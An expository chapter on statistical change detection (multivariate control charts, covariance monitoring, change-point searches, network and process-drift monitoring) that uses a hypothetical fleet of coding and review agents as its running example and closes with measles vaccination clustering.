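Many of a fleet's metrics rise and fall together. On busy days, the example company's coding agents write more changes and its review agents read more. Suppose these two daily counts have a correlation of 0.9. One day, the number of changes written is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, and the number reviewed is 1.5 below its mean. Both are well within limits of ±3 standard deviations, but the combination is very unusual for two counts that are so strongly correlated.

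Hotelling's T-squared, named after the statistician Harold Hotelling, measures how far a day's values are from their means after allowing for the usual correlations:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the day's values and μ the list of their means. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with each metric's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. For two standardised metrics z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

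T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

On the strange day, T² is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 45, well above the limit of 11.8 that gives the usual false-alarm probability of 0.0027. If both metrics had been at +1.5, T² would have been only 2.4. The strange day's value is so much larger because the difference between the two metrics normally has a standard deviation of 0.45. A difference of 3 is therefore 6.7 standard deviations from normal, and 6.7 squared is 45.

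A high T² doesn't show which metrics are responsible. *Common Types of Multivariate Control Charts*, documentation from the software vendor TIBCO, suggests following up with a chart that ranks the variables, then charting the worst ones separately. On the strange day those separate charts would look normal, so an engineer would have to examine the difference between the two counts.

Like a Shewhart chart, T² uses only the latest observation, whereas the multivariate EWMA also uses earlier ones. It smooths every metric with the same weight, Zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁, then computes T² from the smoothed deviations, using their smaller covariance matrix, Σ × λ/(2 − λ). Suppose the number of changes written settles 0.3σ above its old mean and the number reviewed 0.3σ below. Either metric's own Shewhart chart would need about 250 days to signal. The average T² would rise only from 2 to 3.8, well below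 that chart's limit of 11.8. With λ = 0.2, the covariance matrix is nine times smaller, so the average of the smoothed statistic would rise from 2 to about 18, above its limit of slightly less than 11.8. *Statistical learning for change point and anomaly detection in graphs* (Malinovskaya, Otto and Peters, 2020) mentions a use of this chart on a real network of daily flights in the United States, where it detected the start of the Covid lockdown.

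Putting every metric into one T² can make a change in a single metric harder to detect. For all 64 block rates, T² averages 64 when nothing has changed, and its limit is 100. If the rates are uncorrelated and one of them moves by 3σ, the average rises by only 9, and the chance of a signal that day is about 3 percent. With 64 separate charts whose limits are set to give the same overall false-alarm rate, the chance is 14 percent. T² works best when a change runs against a strong correlation between metrics or spreads over many of them.

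### When only the correlation changes

Now suppose the correlation between changes written and changes reviewed flips from +0.9 to −0.9, while both metrics keep their means and variances. The review agents then tend to review fewer changes on days when more are written. Charts of the individual metrics cannot detect this, since each metric's values have the same distribution as before. The T² chart can, because its formula still uses the old correlation. The average T² value rises from 2 to about 19 and crosses the limit on 43 percent of days.

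Engineers also have charts for the covariance matrix. Most estimate the matrix from recent observations, reduce it to one number and plot that number. Ajadi and Zwetsloot (2019), in *Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?*, list several choices, including the determinant, the trace (the sum of the diagonal) and the eigenvalues. They note that different matrices can have the same determinant. For two standardised metrics with correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 at both +0.9 and −0.9, so a determinant chart does not show a flip from one to the other.

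The trace has a different weakness. Ajadi and Zwetsloot first rescale the data so that, in the baseline, every metric has a variance of 1 and all correlations are zero. The trace of the rescaled matrix is then the average T² of the recent observations. That average responds strongly when an old correlation breaks down, but not when a new one appears between metrics that used to be independent. A likelihood-ratio test avoids both problems by comparing the old and new matrices in full. It uses the distance

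D = average T² − ln(new determinant/old determinant) − number of metrics

which is zero only if the matrices are identical.

| Correlation before and after | Determinant | Average T² | D after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to −0.9 | 0.19 to 0.19 | 2 to 19.1 | 17.1 |
| 0.9 to 0 | 0.19 to 1 | 2 to 10.5 | 6.9 |
| 0 to 0.9 | 1 to 0.19 | 2 to 2 | 1.7 |

The last row is worrying for a fleet because it describes groups of agents that used to fail independently and now fail together. T² varies more after such a change, just as the failure rate of 100 agents does when their failures become correlated, so it crosses its limit about once in 77 days instead of once in 370.

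Ajadi and Zwetsloot simulated this kind of change. They tuned all their charts to a run length of about 370, then introduced correlation between independent metrics without changing the variances. With two metrics, the fastest chart took an average of 299 observations to detect a correlation of 0.2, about 130 for 0.6, and 90 for 0.8. With ten metrics, it took 18 observations when all ten became correlated at 0.6, and 144 when only three did.

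The determinant chart took longer to signal when the correlation increased than when nothing changed. Its average time to signal was 372 observations without a change, 438 at a correlation of 0.2, about 3,200 at 0.6 and more than 10,000 at 0.8. The determinant shrinks as correlation grows, and the chart's lower limit was zero, so the change moved the statistic away from the upper limit, the only one it could cross.

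### How much baseline data the covariance matrix needs

A covariance matrix for p metrics has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 3 for two metrics, 15 for five, and 2,080 for the 64 block rates. T² needs the inverse of this matrix, which exists only if there are more baseline observations than metrics. The example company has 64 daily block rates but only 60 days of baseline data, so it cannot compute T² for them.

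Slightly more data would not be enough either. With 200 baseline days, the T² of an unchanged fleet would average 96 instead of 64, and it would cross the limit of 100 on more than a third of ordinary days. Statisticians can raise the limit to correct for this, but that makes the chart less sensitive. With 1,000 baseline days, the average would fall to 69, but few fleets will go nearly three years without a deliberate change. Woodall and colleagues expect a stable baseline to be harder to obtain for networks than for factories.

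Plotting the correlations directly suffers from the same shortage. Over 60 days, two unrelated block rates will typically show a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative. The 64 rates form 2,016 pairs, and the largest of these chance correlations would be around 0.45. The company would do better to pick a few rates that should move together, such as changes written, reviewed and released. Sixty days is a short but usable baseline for five metrics.

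### Searching over possible change times

An operator who gets a signal will want to know when the change happened. Nobody knows the change point τ in advance, so a change-point test tries every candidate. For a shift in the mean of a standardised metric, the steps are:

1. For each possible τ, add up all values from τ to the latest one.
2. Divide the sum by the square root of the number of values in it, which puts long and short stretches on the same scale.
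3. Take the τ with the largest result, ignoring the sign, and signal if that result exceeds a threshold.

The threshold has to be higher than 3, because the largest of many results will often be high by chance.

On the textbook's 15 values, observation 8 scores highest, at 4.55, and the mean did shift there. Observations 7 and 9 score 4.45 and 4.12, so the estimated time of the shift is uncertain by at least an observation or two.

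A CUSUM does nearly the same search. C⁺ equals the largest sum of (y − k) over all possible starting points, and the zero in its formula discards starting points whose sums have fallen below zero. It also estimates the change point as the first observation after C⁺ was last at zero. In the textbook's series that would be observation 2, six steps too early. The chapter used k = 0.5, which suits a shift of 1σ, but the real shift was 1.3σ. With k = 0.65, the largest sum would start at observation 8.

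The same search works for several metrics. For a change in means, T² replaces the scaled sum. For a change in correlations, the test compares the covariance matrices before and after each candidate τ, so it needs enough data on both sides. Woodall and colleagues note that engineers mostly use change-point methods to examine baseline data and EWMA or CUSUM charts for live monitoring. The example company could use both. If its coding agents began to skip review halfway through the 60 baseline days, a change-point test could reveal this before anyone computed control limits from those days.

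### The price of a faster signal

How much delay is added by making false alarms rarer depends on the method. In NIST's table for a one-sided CUSUM, raising h from 4 to 5 increases the average time between false alarms from 336 observations to 930, while the delay in detecting a 1σ shift rises only from 8.4 to 10.4. With a Shewhart chart, increasing the time between false alarms from 370 observations to 1,000 raises the delay from 44 to 91.

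According to the University of the Aegean's lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a CUSUM with k at half the shift has the shortest delay of all charts with the same false-alarm run length. Strictly, the theorem concerns worst-case delay, which is why the EWMA in the table above can match the CUSUM on average delay. The result comes from the CUSUM's connection to the sequential probability ratio test, in which a statistician checks after each observation how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops once the ratio is large enough.

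The same theory gives a rough estimate of the best possible delay:

Delay ≈ ln(average run length without a change)/K

K is the average evidence one observation provides for the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations in a mean, K is δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. For a change in the covariance matrix, K is half of D. The estimate is crude for short delays, but it correctly predicts how much the delay grows when false alarms become rarer. With K = 0.5, going from 336 to 930 observations between false alarms should add ln(930/336)/0.5, or 2.0 observations, to the delay, which matches the difference in NIST's table.

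For a correlation that rises from 0 to 0.8, and a run length of 370, the estimated delay is about 12 observations. The fastest chart in Ajadi and Zwetsloot's simulations took 90, so charts could be faster, but one that came close to 12 would have to be designed for that particular change. For a rise from 0 to 0.1, K is 0.005 and the estimated delay is nearly 1,200 observations, or more than three years at one observation a day. An operator worried about small correlations therefore needs more pairs of metrics that would all change together, or more observations per day.

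### Hourly, daily or weekly figures

How often a metric is recorded affects every chart. Schuh (2013), in *The effect of aggregating data when monitoring a Poisson process*, studied the common practice of counting events in fixed-length intervals instead of recording the time between events. (In a Poisson process, events occur independently at a steady average rate.) Woodall and colleagues draw the general lesson that more aggregation loses more information and makes monitoring worse. They expected the same for networks, but in 2016 nobody had tested it.

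In *The effect of temporal aggregation level in social network monitoring*, Zhao, Driscoll and colleagues (2018) tested aggregation on simulated networks and found that more of it did not always improve detection. In one set of simulations, 20 people formed two communities, and the members of one community began to exchange 50 percent more messages. The monitoring method had 20 time periods to detect the change, using snapshots that each covered 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 periods. Increasing the snapshot length from 2 periods to 5 raised the detection rate by up to 50 percentage points, and increasing it from 5 to 10 raised the rate by up to another 20 points. Detection worsened at 20 periods per snapshot because the method had only one chance to signal. With a larger change and 20 periods per snapshot, more than half of the signals came over ten periods after the change.

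These results probably don't contradict Schuh's. The method that Zhao and colleagues tested compares each new snapshot with a baseline and then discards the snapshot, as a Shewhart chart does with single values. Adding up several periods lets such a method use earlier data. An EWMA or CUSUM already does this, and it can signal after any period instead of only at the end of a long one. Ajadi and Zwetsloot's results fit this explanation. When the variance of two metrics doubled, a smoothed chart of individual observations took 12 observations to signal. A chart that recalculated the trace over the last ten observations took 16, and one that calculated it once for each separate group of ten took 24. The smoothed chart was very poor at detecting decreases in variance, but only because of how its lower limit had been set.

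Long intervals can also erase structure. *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study* reports contacts recorded by Bluetooth. In any five-minute interval, participants formed many small, separate groups and had about two contacts each. In the daily totals, participants averaged about 30 contacts, and the groups were no longer recognisable.

Recording only whether two members communicated, and not how often, causes an even greater loss. When Zhao and colleagues reduced their message counts to yes or no, detection fell to almost zero in the main simulations. Nearly every pair had exchanged at least one message before the change, so a 50 percent increase left nearly every entry at "yes". Yes-or-no data worked well only where contact had been very rare and then became common. For the example company, a daily map of which agents talk to each other would be a poor substitute for block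 rates, because busy groups would look fully connected whether or not their message rates had changed.

Very short intervals can reveal brief problems, but they need different control limits. Suppose that for one hour each night, a fifth of the code changes that would normally get a review skip it. The daily share of reviewed changes drops from 98 to about 97.2 percent, which is inside the limits. An hourly chart should catch the problem, because about nine of that hour's roughly 42 changes go unreviewed instead of the usual one or none. But hourly counts this small don't follow a normal distribution. In a NIST example with an average count of 0.8, close to the company's hourly number of skipped reviews, the upper 3σ limit is 3.48. Chance alone produces a count above that limit with probability 0.009, almost seven times the 0.00135 for normal data. The company would have a false alarm every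 four or five days. If it signalled only at six or more skipped reviews in an hour, false alarms would come about every seven months, and it would still catch most of the bad hours. Hourly figures also follow the working day, so quiet and busy hours need different limits.

### Changes that never reach the data

A chart may miss a change that the underlying records contain. Woodall and colleagues describe a regression-based method for monitoring networks in which the contacts within a group can sometimes be rearranged in any way without affecting the test. An engineer who has kept the individual contacts can still run a different test on them. A company that finds it has been plotting the wrong statistic can do the same if it has kept its traces.

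No such repair is possible if the software never recorded the relevant fact. If the company stores how often its review agents ran but not which agents called them, a change of caller can leave the distribution of every stored number unchanged. K in the delay formula is then zero, and smoothing, multivariate charts and searches over change times raise alarms no more often than they would without the change.

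## Simulations and historical networks with a known change

To compare monitoring methods fairly, an engineer needs data with a change whose timing and nature are certain. Real networks rarely provide this. Woodall and colleagues complain that most researchers demonstrate a new method on a single historical network, where nobody can tell a correct alarm from a false one. In a simulation, the researcher plants the change. Every alarm before it is false, and the number of snapshots between the change and the next alarm is the delay. (A snapshot is the network recorded over one period, such as a day.)

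*Modeling and Detecting Change in Temporal Networks* (Wilson, Stevens and Woodall, 2016) has the simulations most relevant to a fleet operator. It charted block rates and tested them on changes that included groups merging and splitting.

### A network model with groups

Their simulated networks come from a degree-corrected stochastic block model. Each pair of groups has its own block rate, and "degree-corrected" means that some members of a group can be busier than others. For two members u and v,

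Expected interactions = θᵤ × θᵥ × P

where P is the block rate for their two groups and θ is a member's activity relative to the average of its group, which is always 1. With P = 0.1, a member who is 50 percent more active than average and one who is 20 percent more active would have 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.18 interactions per snapshot on average. The actual number is a random count from a Poisson distribution with that mean.

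Wilson and colleagues estimate each block rate by dividing the number of interactions between two groups by the number of possible pairs. They plot the rate on a Shewhart chart, which tests each snapshot separately. They also chart the standard deviation of θ within each group, which measures how unevenly activity is spread among its members. Suppose the example company's 25 review agents handle equal numbers of changes, and then one agent starts handling 60 percent of them. The average θ stays at 1, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 2.9.

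The model ignores the direction of messages, so the company's eight groups would have 36 block rates instead of 64. One chart per block rate and one spread chart per group makes 44 charts.

### Two groups become one

Suppose a network has two groups of 25, and pairs interact at a rate of 0.2 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. The groups then merge into one group of 50, and every pair interacts at 0.15, the average of the old rates.

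| Expected interactions per snapshot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the first group (300 pairs) | 60 | 45 |
| Inside the second group (300 pairs) | 60 | 45 |
| Between the groups (625 pairs) | 62.5 | 93.8 |
| Total | 182.5 | 183.8 |
| Share between the groups | 34% | 51% |

The total varies by about 13.5 from one snapshot to the next, so an increase of 1.3 is hard to distinguish from normal variation. A Shewhart chart of the total would take about 350 snapshots on average to signal, barely fewer than the 370 it takes when nothing has changed. Interaction counts for individual members wouldn't help either, since each member's expected count rises only from 7.3 to 7.35.

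The between-group rate rises by half. With 100 members and a baseline of 1,000 snapshots, Wilson and colleagues report that the chart for this rate signaled after an average of 1.66 snapshots. The two within-group charts took about 28 and 40 snapshots, and the spread chart took 247. Without any change, the four charts ran for an average of 317 to 447 snapshots before signaling. The spread chart's long delay is reasonable because a merger doesn't make activity much more uneven.

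These numbers are rough. The two within-group charts should perform identically, since the groups have the same size and rates, so the gap between 28 and 40 must come from chance. Under the model's formula, the between-group count in a network of 100 should jump by about eight standard deviations, enough to trigger the chart in the first snapshot almost every time. But the reported run length is about the same for 50, 100 and 500 members, which the paper notes without explaining. The simulated rates probably varied more than the formula implies. The results are therefore more reliable as a ranking of the charts than as a forecast of delays.

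### Why a split is harder to detect than a merger

The merger was one of six changes that Wilson and colleagues introduced. This table gives the average run length of the fastest chart for each change in networks of 100 members. Where they tested several sizes of change, the table shows results for a medium increase in rates (0.05) and the largest increase in unevenness.

| Planted change | Fastest chart | Baseline of 1,000 snapshots | Baseline of 50 snapshots |
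|---|---|---|---|
| One group interacts more | That group's rate | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| Everyone interacts more | Between-group rate | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Activity becomes more uneven in one group | Spread | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Activity becomes more uneven in both groups | Spread | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Two groups merge | Between-group rate | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| One group splits in half | That group's rate | 33.9 | 145 |

The charts clearly failed on the split. With only 25 baseline snapshots, the best chart took about 250 snapshots to signal it. One of the charts averaged 534 snapshots between false alarms with the same baseline, so a real split only cut the wait for a signal by about half. For a company that takes one snapshot a day, 250 snapshots is more than eight months. The short baseline barely affected detection of the merger, which still took only 1.84 snapshots.

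Splits and mergers give different results because the charts keep using the old group labels. When two groups merge, those labels still mark the boundary across which interactions have increased. When a group of 50 splits into halves, the interaction rate between the halves drops from 0.2 to 0.1, but no chart tracks that rate because nobody knew beforehand who would end up in which half. The chart for the whole group combines the lower rate with the unchanged rates inside the halves, so it falls only from 0.2 to about 0.15.

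A fall of 0.05 is also harder to detect than a rise of 0.05. A chart that detects a rise in one group's rate in 10 snapshots needs 34 to detect a fall of the same size. This is partly because Poisson counts vary less when their mean is lower, so fewer fall below the lower limit.

Even 34 snapshots is optimistic for an operator who watches all four charts. If the charts give false alarms independently, there will be one about every 94 snapshots, and a slow signal of a real split will be hard to tell from a false alarm.

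### Senators' votes and Enron's e-mails

Historical networks contain real behaviour, but the "known" change in them is a matter of interpretation. Wilson and colleagues applied their charts to the United States Senate from 1867 to 2015. They linked senators who voted the same way on at least 75 percent of bills, treated the two parties as groups, and used the first 25 Congresses (two-year terms) as the baseline.

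The between-party rate was unusually high from 1969 to 1977, late in the era of the "Rockefeller Republicans", moderates who supported civil rights laws and often voted with Democrats. An EWMA chart, which averages recent values, showed unusually high rates within both parties in the Congress that began in 1995, when other researchers had also found growing polarisation. The Shewhart chart signalled this later. The rates had varied so much in the baseline that its lower limits for all three were below zero, so it could not have signalled a fall in any of them.

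The signals fit political history well, but Wilson and colleagues looked for the explanation after seeing them. Because most senators stay from one Congress to the next, one unusual Congress is likely to be followed by another, so four signals in a row are weaker evidence than four independent ones. The best argument for the charts is that they separated cooperation between the parties from unity within them, even though both would raise the total number of links.

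The most popular test network consists of e-mails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Priebe, Conroy and colleagues (2005), in *Scan Statistics on Enron Graphs*, used it to demonstrate a method for finding small groups that suddenly communicate more. The name comes from geographic scan statistics, which search a map for clusters of disease. The graph version works in five steps:

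1. For each person, count the links to direct contacts, then all links in the neighbourhood formed by the person and those contacts, then all links in the wider neighbourhood that includes the contacts' own contacts.
2. Compare each count with the same person's average over the previous 20 snapshots, in standard deviations.
3. For each type of count, keep only the highest result in the network.
4. Compare that maximum with the maxima of the previous 20 snapshots.
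5. Signal if it is more than five standard deviations above their average.

The method needs no group labels, and an investigator can start with the person who has the highest result. But Woodall and colleagues expected it to detect only very large changes quickly, because one person's count can rise a lot without becoming the highest in the network. Its moving baseline also comes to include any change that isn't detected soon, and the method stops signalling a lasting change even after detecting it.

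Reisi Gahrooei and Paynabar (2017), in *Change Detection in a Dynamic Stream of Attributed Networks*, used the job titles of Enron's staff instead. Their model predicts each week's e-mails among chief executives, presidents, and managers and directors, and an EWMA chart tracks the prediction errors. The chart signalled between weeks 79 and 89, around the time the scandal became public. They estimated the contact rate for each pair of roles and found that e-mails between chief executives jumped in weeks 76 and 89. A separate chart of those e-mails detected both jumps.

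The second step is more instructive for a fleet operator. The first chart averages the errors over all pairs, so an increase between some roles and a decrease between others could partly cancel. The separate chart can't miss a change in that way, but Reisi Gahrooei and Paynabar chose it after they had seen where to look.

### The same changes, many methods

*Monitoring dynamic networks* (Yu, Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 methods on the same simulated changes. Twelve were EWMA charts of whole-network summaries, such as the typical number of links per member, how closely members cluster, and the longest of the shortest paths between members. The others were the scan method, the block-rate charts, and a T² chart of individual members' activity. Each method had 200 baseline snapshots and then 50 to detect the change, and each test was run 1,000 times.

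No method was best at everything. When two groups merged, the block-rate charts clearly performed best. The scan method and several summaries signalled in fewer than a quarter of the runs, about as often as they did when nothing had changed. Some other summaries usually detected the merger, but only after a long delay. When one of two equal groups became busier, a plain summary of the number of links did almost as well as the block-rate charts, but it did worse as the busy group became a smaller part of the network. When that group made up only a tenth of the members, only the block-rate charts still worked adequately.

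The block rates also did well on splits in this study, which seems to contradict Wilson and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues gave the charts the labels of the two future groups in advance, so a chart could follow the rate between them directly. Their result applies to an operator who already suspects a particular dividing line, such as agents on two different models, while Wilson and colleagues' result applies to one who doesn't.

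The comparison also favours block rates because Yu and colleagues generated all their networks from the block model, which those charts estimate, and because Wilson and Stevens were among the co-authors. The poor results of the whole-network summaries on mergers are still credible, because they also follow from the arithmetic in the merger table.

Kodali, Sengupta and colleagues (2019) viewed simple summaries more favourably in *The Value of Summary Statistics for Anomaly Detection in Temporally-Evolving Networks*. They charted density (the share of possible links that exist), the largest number of links any member has, and two combinations of these figures. For a fair comparison, they set every method to the same false-alarm rate of 3 percent per snapshot. The simple summaries often detected planted changes better than the scan method.

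Both conclusions can be right. Kodali and colleagues compared the summaries with the scan method, not with block rates, and the scan method also did badly for Yu and colleagues. Density is the total number of interactions in another form, so it is good for detecting changes in the amount of communication, but the merger leaves it almost unchanged. Using several summaries can also matter more than which one is chosen, since *Anomaly Detection in Time Series of Graphs using Fusion of Graph Invariants* (2012) found that a combination of several network measures could outperform each of them alone, both in simulations and on the Enron e-mails.

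### Networks with a memory

Most of these simulations generate each snapshot independently of the one before. But agents that share a project for a week will have similar interactions every day. When Yu and colleagues let about half of each network carry over into the next snapshot, most methods gave a false alarm in 20 to 50 percent of the 50-snapshot runs. An operator can widen the limits to prevent this, but only with a good estimate of how similar successive days are.

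Another solution is to model the carry-over and chart only what the model fails to predict. Reisi Gahrooei and Paynabar tested this on simulated weekly contacts among 50 students whose habits drifted slowly. They tuned three methods to average 200 weeks between false alarms, then introduced a medium-sized drop in contact. The model with carry-over detected the drop after 8.6 weeks on average, compared with 59 weeks for a method that predicted each week from the previous few and 113 for one that used only the latest week. The simpler methods needed much wider limits to avoid false alarms from the ordinary drift. The one that used only the latest week also had only one good chance to detect the drop, because after that it was comparing the changed network with itself. As with the block rates, the best-performing method had an advantage because the data were simulated from the same kind of model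 it used.

Malinovskaya and Otto (2021), in *Online network monitoring*, handle memory with a temporal exponential random graph model. The basic version gives every possible network Y a probability proportional to

exp(θ₁s₁(Y) + θ₂s₂(Y) + …)

where each s counts some feature of the network, such as its triangles, and its weight θ (unrelated to the θ in the block model) expresses how strongly the network favours that feature. The temporal version adds features that compare the network with its predecessor. Malinovskaya and Otto used four: the number of links, triangles, one-way links, and links or gaps that persist from one snapshot to the next. They estimated the weights over the last 7 or 14 snapshots and followed them all with one multivariate chart.

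In one set of tests on networks of 100 members, a fraction of the one-way links became two-way at a single moment. The charts gave a false alarm every 50 snapshots on average, which is frequent.

| One-way links made mutual | Best delay, charting the weights | Best delay, charting the average counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29 snapshots | 29 snapshots |
| 1% | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

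These delays are for the best smoothing in each case, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. With the worst smoothing tested, the 2 percent change took up to 6 snapshots to detect on charts of the weights and up to 19 on charts of the counts.

This approach needs no group labels, so it could detect some splits that block rates miss. For instance, a group that splits in half often loses triangles. But someone has to choose the features beforehand, and the chart may miss a change that affects only features they left out. Malinovskaya and Otto assume that users can usually predict what kinds of anomaly might occur, which is a strong assumption for agents that organise their own work.

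### Drift in the order of steps

Process mining reconstructs how an organisation works from its software logs. These logs resemble a fleet's data more closely than e-mails do, because each trace records the steps of one case in order, such as an insurance claim. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) reviewed 45 papers on processes that change over time. It separates methods that only detect a change from those that also locate it.

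Researchers mostly score these methods by F-score and delay, both defined in *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020). The F-score combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real changes the method finds. It is 1 when both are perfect. The delay is the number of traces the method reads between a change and its detection.

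*A Conformance Checking-based Approach for Drift Detection in Business Processes* (2019) tests how well new traces fit a model of the old process. A trace that the model doesn't allow is a sign of change. On one type of planted change, this method and two others scored a perfect 1.0, but with average delays of about 6, 6 and 78 traces. A fourth scored 0.2. At the example company's 1,000 requests a day, 6 traces would arrive in about 9 minutes and 78 in just under two hours.

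These methods can detect a change this quickly because they examine individual traces, whereas a chart of daily block rates gets one value a day. They would be especially useful for detecting the bypassed review, because if release used to follow review and now often follows coding directly, the order of steps has changed even if the number of messages hasn't. But if the log names only the steps, these methods would not detect that one review agent had taken over most of the work, or that all the reviewers had begun to miss the same faults.

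False alarms vary widely between methods. In *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (2021), 97 percent of the new method's alarms were real, compared with 30 percent for an older method on the same logs. With noise added to the logs, the new method's average F-score was 0.8 at the looser of two error tolerances. Results also depend on a method's settings. The method in *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) scored 1.0 on three synthetic logs and 0.89 on a fourth. Analysing clusters of related behaviour separately raised the fourth score to 1.0. Agents that choose their own next step probably produce more varied traces than an office procedure does, so an operator can expect longer delays and more false alarms than in these tests.

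### Several changes at once and groups nobody has labelled

Almost all the simulations introduce a single change into an otherwise stable network. In a real fleet, a model update might change how much agents communicate and with whom at the same time. Suppose the two groups of 25 merge while all interaction falls by a third. The merger alone would raise the between-group rate from 0.1 to 0.15, but the overall decline brings it back to 0.1, so the chart that detected the merger in under two snapshots has no change to detect. The within-group rates drop from 0.2 to 0.1, so those charts do signal, but an engineer who reads them would conclude that two separate groups had become less active. Plotting the between-group share of all interactions would avoid this mistake, since it still rises from 34 to 51 percent.

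Wrong group labels also make the charts less sensitive. If 5 of the 25 members in each group carry the other group's label, the measured between-group rate starts at 0.132 instead of 0.1, and the merger raises it by only 0.018, about a third of the true increase. If each labelled group contains half of each real group, every measured rate is about 0.15 both before and after the merger, so the block-rate charts can't detect it.

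The example company knows each agent's official job, but its agents may have formed working groups that don't match those jobs. Wilson and colleagues suggest finding the groups by running a clustering algorithm on the average baseline network. They cite a proof that, in a simple version of their model, the algorithm finds the right groups if the baseline is long enough. This requires the members and their groups to stay the same throughout the baseline. The Senate met neither condition, so they grouped senators by party instead. In a fleet, operators often add and remove agents, and Woodall and colleagues warn that arrivals and departures can themselves trigger signals that nobody cares about.

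Researchers can make tests more realistic by introducing known changes into real data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field's reliance on oversimplified synthetic data. It tests 14 detectors by introducing four kinds of change, both abrupt and gradual, into seven real datasets. These datasets are streams of records rather than networks, but an operator could similarly alter a copy of the fleet's traces, for example by rerouting a tenth of the code changes past review from a chosen day. The copy would keep the real normal variation, and the operator would know the date of the change, but the copy could not show how the other agents would have reacted.

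## Vaccination averages that hid the risk of measles outbreaks

Health authorities judge a population's protection against measles mainly by one average, the share of children who have been vaccinated. The World Health Organization's target is 95 percent. A state can meet this target whether its unvaccinated children are spread across a thousand schools or concentrated in twenty. If they are spread out, a child who brings measles to school will mostly meet immune classmates, but if they are concentrated in a few schools, the virus can pass from one unvaccinated child to the next. This is probably the best-measured case of an average that stays on target while structure changes the risk.

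### The reproduction number and the 95 percent target

Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by its basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. For measles they usually put it between 12 and 18. If a proportion v of the population is immune through vaccination, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, only a proportion 1 − v of those infections can happen:

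R = R₀(1 − v)

With R₀ = 15 and v = 95 percent, R is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. Each case causes less than one new case on average, and a chain that starts with one traveller ends after about four cases, including the traveller's. R is 1 when v = 1 − 1/R₀, which is 93.3 percent for R₀ = 15. Above this herd-immunity threshold, outbreaks die out even though some people are still susceptible. The 95 percent target comes partly from this calculation.

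The target has a smaller safety margin than it seems to, because v counts only people whom the vaccine protects. Two doses protect about 97 percent of recipients, so if 95 percent of people have had both doses, almost 8 percent are still susceptible and R is about 1.2.

### A correction for clustering

The formula also fails when unvaccinated people tend to meet each other. Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, corrected it with one extra factor, φ:

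R* = R₀(1 − v)φ

Two curves determine φ. The clustering curve, τ(r), shows how much likelier than average people are to be unvaccinated if they live at distance r from an unvaccinated person. The contact curve, g(r), shows what share of a person's contacts happen at distance r from home. φ is the average of τ over all those contacts:

φ = ∫ g(r) τ(r) dr

Suppose that an unvaccinated person's neighbours are twice as likely as average to be unvaccinated, and that 70 percent of the person's contacts are with neighbours. If the other 30 percent are with people from groups with average vaccination rates, φ is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. R rises from 0.75 to about 1.3, with coverage still at 95 percent.

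Truelove and colleagues calculated R* for four levels of clustering, with R₀ = 15 and 95 percent of people successfully vaccinated. They took contact curves from three real populations. They also ran 10,000 simulations for each level of clustering, each starting with one infected person introduced into a population of 100,000. They defined an outbreak as at least 5 percent of susceptible people catching the disease.

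| Clustering | τ next door | R*, contacts as in southern China | R*, contacts as in rural Zambia | R*, contacts as in the United States | Simulated chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Low | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1% |
| Medium | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 7% |
| High | 2 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 23% |

(The contacts in the simulation differed slightly from those in the other columns, so the 23 percent belongs to an R* of 1.24.)

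The American contact curve comes from mobile phone data. Americans travel further from home, so they meet more people from outside their own cluster, and R* stays below 1 even when clustering is high. Two countries could therefore have the same vaccination map, but only one could sustain an outbreak.

Distance is only a rough measure of contact, however, because people also choose whom they spend time with. In 2014, an outbreak of 380 cases hit a large Amish community in Ohio where coverage may have been as low as 8 percent, although more than 92 percent of the state's kindergartners had been vaccinated. For people who mostly meet members of their own community, the American column probably understates the risk.

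R* is also a better predictor of whether an outbreak will start than of how large it will become. When Truelove and colleagues put R* into a model without geography, that model gave nearly the same outbreak probabilities as the spatial simulation. But at R* = 2, the average outbreak size was 51 percent in one model and 82 percent in the other.

### Present outcomes and latent risk

Until someone brings the virus in, neither the clustered nor the unclustered population has measles, so their present outcomes are the same. They differ in latent risk, the harm that the current structure would allow if something triggered it. Health agencies use case counts to detect outbreaks that have already begun, but these counts measure only the present outcome.

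A health department that has seen three travellers arrive with measles without starting an outbreak has learned little about whether its population is clustered. If each introduction has a 23 percent chance of starting an outbreak, the clustered population will get through three introductions without one 46 percent of the time, and through ten about 7 percent of the time.

Truelove and colleagues estimated this latent risk for Tanzania, using household surveys that recorded children's vaccinations and approximate locations. In 1999, coverage was about 76 percent, which implied an R of 3.6, or 4.5 with clustering. By 2010, coverage had risen to 92 percent. The ordinary formula gave an R of 1.17, but φ was 1.56, so R* was about 1.8. With clustering included, Tanzania was 3.5 percentage points short of the coverage it needed, compared with 1.1 points under the ordinary formula.

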